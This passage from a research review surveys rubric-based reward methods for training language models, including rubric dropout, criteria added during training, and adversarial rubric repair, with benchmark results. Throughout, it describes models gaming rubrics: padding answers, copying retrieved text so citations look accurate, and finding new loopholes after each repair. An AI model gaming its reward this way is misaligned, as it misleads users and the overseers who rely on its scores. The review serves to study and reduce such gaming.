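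Removing all credit whenever a requirement failed scored 54.6, worse than simple addition. Under this rule, a judge that wrongly fails one criterion also removes deserved credit for others. In human-labelled cases, the rule kept 23% of the deserved credit, while GEAR kept 65%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* likewise found no advantage in all-or-nothing groups. A version that gave each group partial credit scored 36.3 on appropriateness, about the same as the full method.

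Other designs are stricter. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and sets the whole reward to zero if the model fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Additional criteria count only if the answer passes this test. *CARE* (2026) also cancels the whole reward when an answer breaks a designated rule, whereas a ProRubric failure clause cancels only its own group. Such vetoes prevent other points from offsetting the errors they cover, but they make a judge's mistake on a single criterion much more harmful.

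People also preferred GEAR's answers to those from additive training in 72.9% of the blind comparisons that didn't end in a tie. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medical facts were right. GEAR's main tests compare trained models with each other, so they don't show whether training improved on the starting model's answers. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their graph can't restore a criterion the rubric leaves out.

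## Changing the criteria during training

The scoring rules in the previous section change how points are combined but keep the list of criteria written before training. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 are based on the idea that the fixed list itself is the weakness. Two of them can add an error type missing from the original rubric, while the other two can only hide, reword or reweight existing criteria.

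### Hiding criteria at random

A fixed criterion rewards the same trick at every training step. For example, a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn the points for good organization regardless of the content. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a new random share of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

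Suppose one answer beats a rival by 4 points on a single criterion, while another beats the same rival by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both leads average 2 points, but the first disappears half the time and the second only one time in sixteen. The reward for a trick that satisfies only one criterion is therefore erratic, which may slow the learning of such tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

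Dropout can't penalize an unlisted error, because the error's weight is zero in every subset and therefore zero on average. The incentive to pad should also survive, because a long answer that mentions everything has a lead spread across many criteria, which dropout hardly changes. If only one criterion penalizes false claims, removing half the criteria removes that penalty about half the time. The researchers suggest exempting vital criteria from removal but did not test this.

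The experiments used Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on RubricHub's medical and science prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored the models' answers to separate test questions that had their own rubrics. When the medical rubrics stayed fixed during training, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%.

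Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's medical score was 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half the criteria removed. In science, the scores were 50.4% and 57.4%. The peak scores with and without dropout were much closer together, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. Even with dropout, the science model lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. Removing 60% of the medical criteria gave a score of 27.7%, slightly worse than removing none.

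Some of these gains could be due to chance. With half the medical criteria removed, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, but a second run of the same training scored 23.1%. Results also varied between runs for a variant that removes similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same trick. Its reported advantage of 2.8 points for this model comes from the second runs, and in the first runs it was 1.1 points behind.

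Two of the study's measures, the gap between the judges' scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge credits, measure only disagreement between judges. The stronger judge's score is better evidence because the test rubrics share no criteria with the training rubrics, but it is still a checklist score. The researchers did not count false claims or compare answers without a rubric.

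### Adding criteria from pairs of answers

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria to the rubric during training. At each step, the current model and a control model answer the same prompt. The control is either the starting model or the version from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of gaming, and turns them into weighted criteria. It then merges duplicates and adds the remaining criteria, about eight, to the human-written ones. The judge scores the answers against the combined list.

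One of the researchers' examples shows how a new type of failure can enter a rubric. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers include this, so both score 9 out of 9. The first adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The second adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but doesn't help the user. After comparing them, o3-mini might add 3 points for leaving out unnecessary chemistry, which would make including it a listed error for this prompt. New criteria always have positive weights, so they reward avoiding a fault instead of deducting points for it. The first answer would then score 12 out of 12 and the second 9 out of 12, or 0.75.

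A comparison exposes a fault only if one answer has it and the other doesn't. Two consecutive versions of a model may share a fault that has grown slowly, so it is useful to compare against the starting model, which doesn't have the faults that training introduced.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do to a training update:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

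Here $g_U$ is the update the complete set of criteria would produce, and $g_R$ is the update from the listed ones. The square root measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to its parameters, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the limit, but the actual error can still grow. For example, if a rubric omits both completeness and relevance, their effects on the update may partly cancel out, and adding only one of them removes that cancellation.

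The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers without a prompt-specific rubric.

| Training criteria | AlpacaEval win rate | Same, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Fixed rubrics plus general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
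| Added criteria, starting model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Added criteria, previous version as control | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

These comparisons can detect errors outside the list. Fixed rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but adjusting for length removed the entire gain. With criteria added during training, a gain of two or three points remained after the adjustment. Attaching the same general requirements to every prompt produced nearly as large an adjusted gain, so part of the benefit may not depend on updating the list during training.

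New criteria can also encourage padding. In one example, a user asks for an economical way to synthesize a chemical, and the method adds 13 criteria. One rewards a concise answer, but others reward reaction monitoring, purification, an alternative route and advice on scaling up. The study doesn't report false claims or omissions separately, so it can't show which errors became rarer.

### Rewording and reweighting

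Some listed criteria are worded too loosely to work. If a medical rubric gives credit for considering the patient's location, an answer can earn it just by saying that guidelines differ by region. *MetaRubric* would change the criterion to require asking where the patient lives.

The method alternates between training the model and adjusting the rubric. While the model trains, the judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three counts toward the total. The total can't exceed a rating of how well evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole. Poor relevance, coherence or concision can cut the total by up to half.

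Between training stages, a separate grading pass finds the groups of criteria that the model fails most often and raises their weights. At the published settings, a group with a failure rate 30 percentage points above the average gains only about 3% in weight, and no weight can rise by more than 20%. A model also proposes clearer wording for a criterion. The new wording replaces the old only if it brings verdicts on held-out answers closer to a reference panel's and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

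That last condition stops the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does. It also prevents a revision from adding an error type, so only the overall ratings, which stay the same throughout, can protect against unlisted falsehoods or padding.

On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed rubric, and 13.0 with MetaRubric. Freezing both the wording and the weights of MetaRubric's criteria lowered the score to about 9.9, which suggests that changing the rubric mattered. However, a different reinforcement learning algorithm reached 13.3 without changing the rubric.

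When the researchers retrained the model from the beginning with the final rubric, it scored only 9.0. They argue that the order of the changes matters because each revision suits the errors the model is making at that stage. They ran each setting only once, so the result could also be due to chance. GPT-5.5 scored the answers against physicians' criteria that weren't used in training, but these scores measure only accuracy, so answers could have become less complete or more padded without affecting the scores.

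### Attacking the rubric before training

Instead of waiting for the model to exploit a rubric, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes in advance. (This Yang is not the lead author of *Rubric Dropout*.) Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model has written from the question alone, then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but has a serious defect, and describes the defect.
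2. The judge checks that the answer really does get full marks.
3. A second judge, who doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and harmful.
4. A repair model rewrites the rubric so that the answer fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair. In one example, the attacker answers a question about the capital of France by correctly naming Paris but placing it in Asia. The original rubric covers only the city's name, so the repair adds a check on the extra claim.

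The researchers first tested whether each rubric gave the better of two existing answers a higher score. Average accuracy across nine test sets rose from 70.1% with the original rubrics to 77.1% with the repaired ones. It rose to only 71.7% when the researchers asked a model to describe possible defects without writing an answer that contained them.

They then trained three small Qwen models on everyday questions and tested them on HealthBench-Hard. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy score rose from 21.4 before training to 22.3 with the original rubrics and to 23.8 with the repaired ones. Its completeness score rose from 13.6 to 15.2 with the original rubrics and to 18.4 with the repaired ones. All three models trained on repaired rubrics improved on all five of the benchmark's qualities, rather than gaining on some at the expense of others. Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 30.2%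 with the original rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones.

This is the most direct of the four tests for errors outside the training list, but the researchers raised negative HealthBench scores to zero before averaging. An answer that already scored zero or below could therefore become more harmful without lowering the average. The rubric also stays fixed once training begins, so it covers only the failures the attacker thought of.

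### New escapes after each repair

A new penalty may lead the model to exploit another loophole. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of this. The paper's system writes its own tasks and rubrics, attacks and repairs the rubrics, and uses the results to improve the instructions for writing later ones. After the first repair during training, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

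The new exploits gained less over honest answers. In tests before training, the exploit's average lead over an honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01 after repair, on a scale where full marks are 1. Some drop was guaranteed, because the average covers only the repairs that the system accepted, and it accepts a repair only if the lead shrinks. The trained model's scores are more independent evidence. On HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of physician-written tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.424 when trained with unrepaired rubrics, 0.506 when the system kept improving its tasks and rubrics, and 0.533 when the attacker was added.

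The kind of repair also matters. Dai and colleagues classified 12,147 cases in which the answer with the highest rubric score lost when answers were compared without the rubric. In a third of these cases, the answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized. In 1% or less, the problem was that the rubric didn't require some useful content. Yet about four fifths of the criteria added in repairs rewarded content rather than penalizing errors, so many repairs may not have directly addressed the most common problem.

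In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research reports with citations, and added penalties for tricks as they appeared. One trick was to copy retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look accurate. Without criteria that changed during training, the model's average score on three outside benchmarks was up to 2 points lower. The system keeps the criteria that best separate the current answers and discards those on which every answer scores the same. This saves effort, but it can discard a penalty for an error that every answer contains, or for one that the model has stopped making and might make again.

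*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that once further repairs stop changing the best behavior under the reward, that behavior is at least as good as a chosen reference model's. The proof assumes that the feedback correctly reflects how far each behavior falls short of the best possible one. Feedback from a judge that shares the model's misconceptions wouldn't meet this condition.

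### Shared blind spots and a moving score

MetaRubric's published setup uses GPT-5.4-mini as the training judge, the writer of revisions, the reviewer and the reference panel. If the model misunderstands a medical guideline, all four roles can agree and still be wrong. RubricArmor also uses one model for attack, repair and review, and acknowledges that the quality judge's mistakes can spread into the rubric.

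In 14% of the cases that Dai and colleagues classified, a correct answer lost points because the rubric's expected answer was wrong, outdated or only one of several defensible choices. In the limewater example, Rezaei and colleagues present the remark that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as worth rewarding, but sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. If a comparison added a criterion based on this remark, the criterion would reward a false claim.

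Training can still improve a model when one model fills several roles. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both judge and rubric writer, reinforcement learning raised the average score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when they used GPT models. Dai and colleagues' system scored 10.3 points higher than training on unrepaired rubrics when a copy of the 9-billion-parameter starting model filled every supporting role, and a different judge confirmed the gain. A rubric writer can have more information than the model in training if it is given search results or several answers side by side. But other models did the final scoring in both studies, so an error common to all the models would go unnoticed.

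Changing the list also makes the reward a poor measure of progress. After repairs, the average reward for the 9-billion-parameter model's answers to the same tasks fell from 0.71 to 0.55. The scoring had become stricter, so the fall doesn't mean the answers were worse. The solution is a separate test that never changes, such as the one Rezaei and colleagues use, which scores held-out questions with only the original human-written criteria. This makes different stages of training comparable, although it can't measure the errors that prompted the new criteria.

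### Error types kept for checking

Developers can also leave an error type out of the reward and use it only to check the trained model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the same judges preferred one model with the rubric and the other without it. The researchers could treat this as a warning because they had not trained on the rubric-free ratings.

The drawback of reserving an error for testing is that training doesn't correct it. That would be hard to defend for wrong drug doses, so developers should train against dangerous errors and test for them with new questions and a different judge. Such a test can show whether the model has learned to avoid the error, but not whether other errors have replaced it. To detect those, developers need to keep some error types out of the reward. Filler and vague wording are good candidates because a single instance usually does limited harm and training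 is likely to shift errors into both.

Even a reserved check loses some of its independence if developers use it to choose between models. If they compare many versions and pick the one with the least detected filler, that version may have scored well partly because the check misses its kind of filler. Dai and colleagues avoided this by always reporting the last version of each model instead of the best-scoring one.

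Adding a reserved check to the reward makes its results much less reliable. Suppose the check finds filler in 10% of answers before training against false claims and 25% afterwards, so the developers know that errors have shifted. They add the check to the reward and train again, and the rate falls to 5%. The model may have stopped writing filler, or it may have learned to write filler that the check doesn't recognize. The developers need a new check to find out which has happened.

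This ambiguity already affects some published results, including the drop in hedges under the ambiguity penalty for image captions and the higher win rate under the relevance reward for factual answers. *MetaRubric* reports how many questions a small reader model can answer using only the trained model's response. The reward includes the same kind of test, so this score isn't an independent check for missing information, and an increase may partly reflect training on that kind of test.
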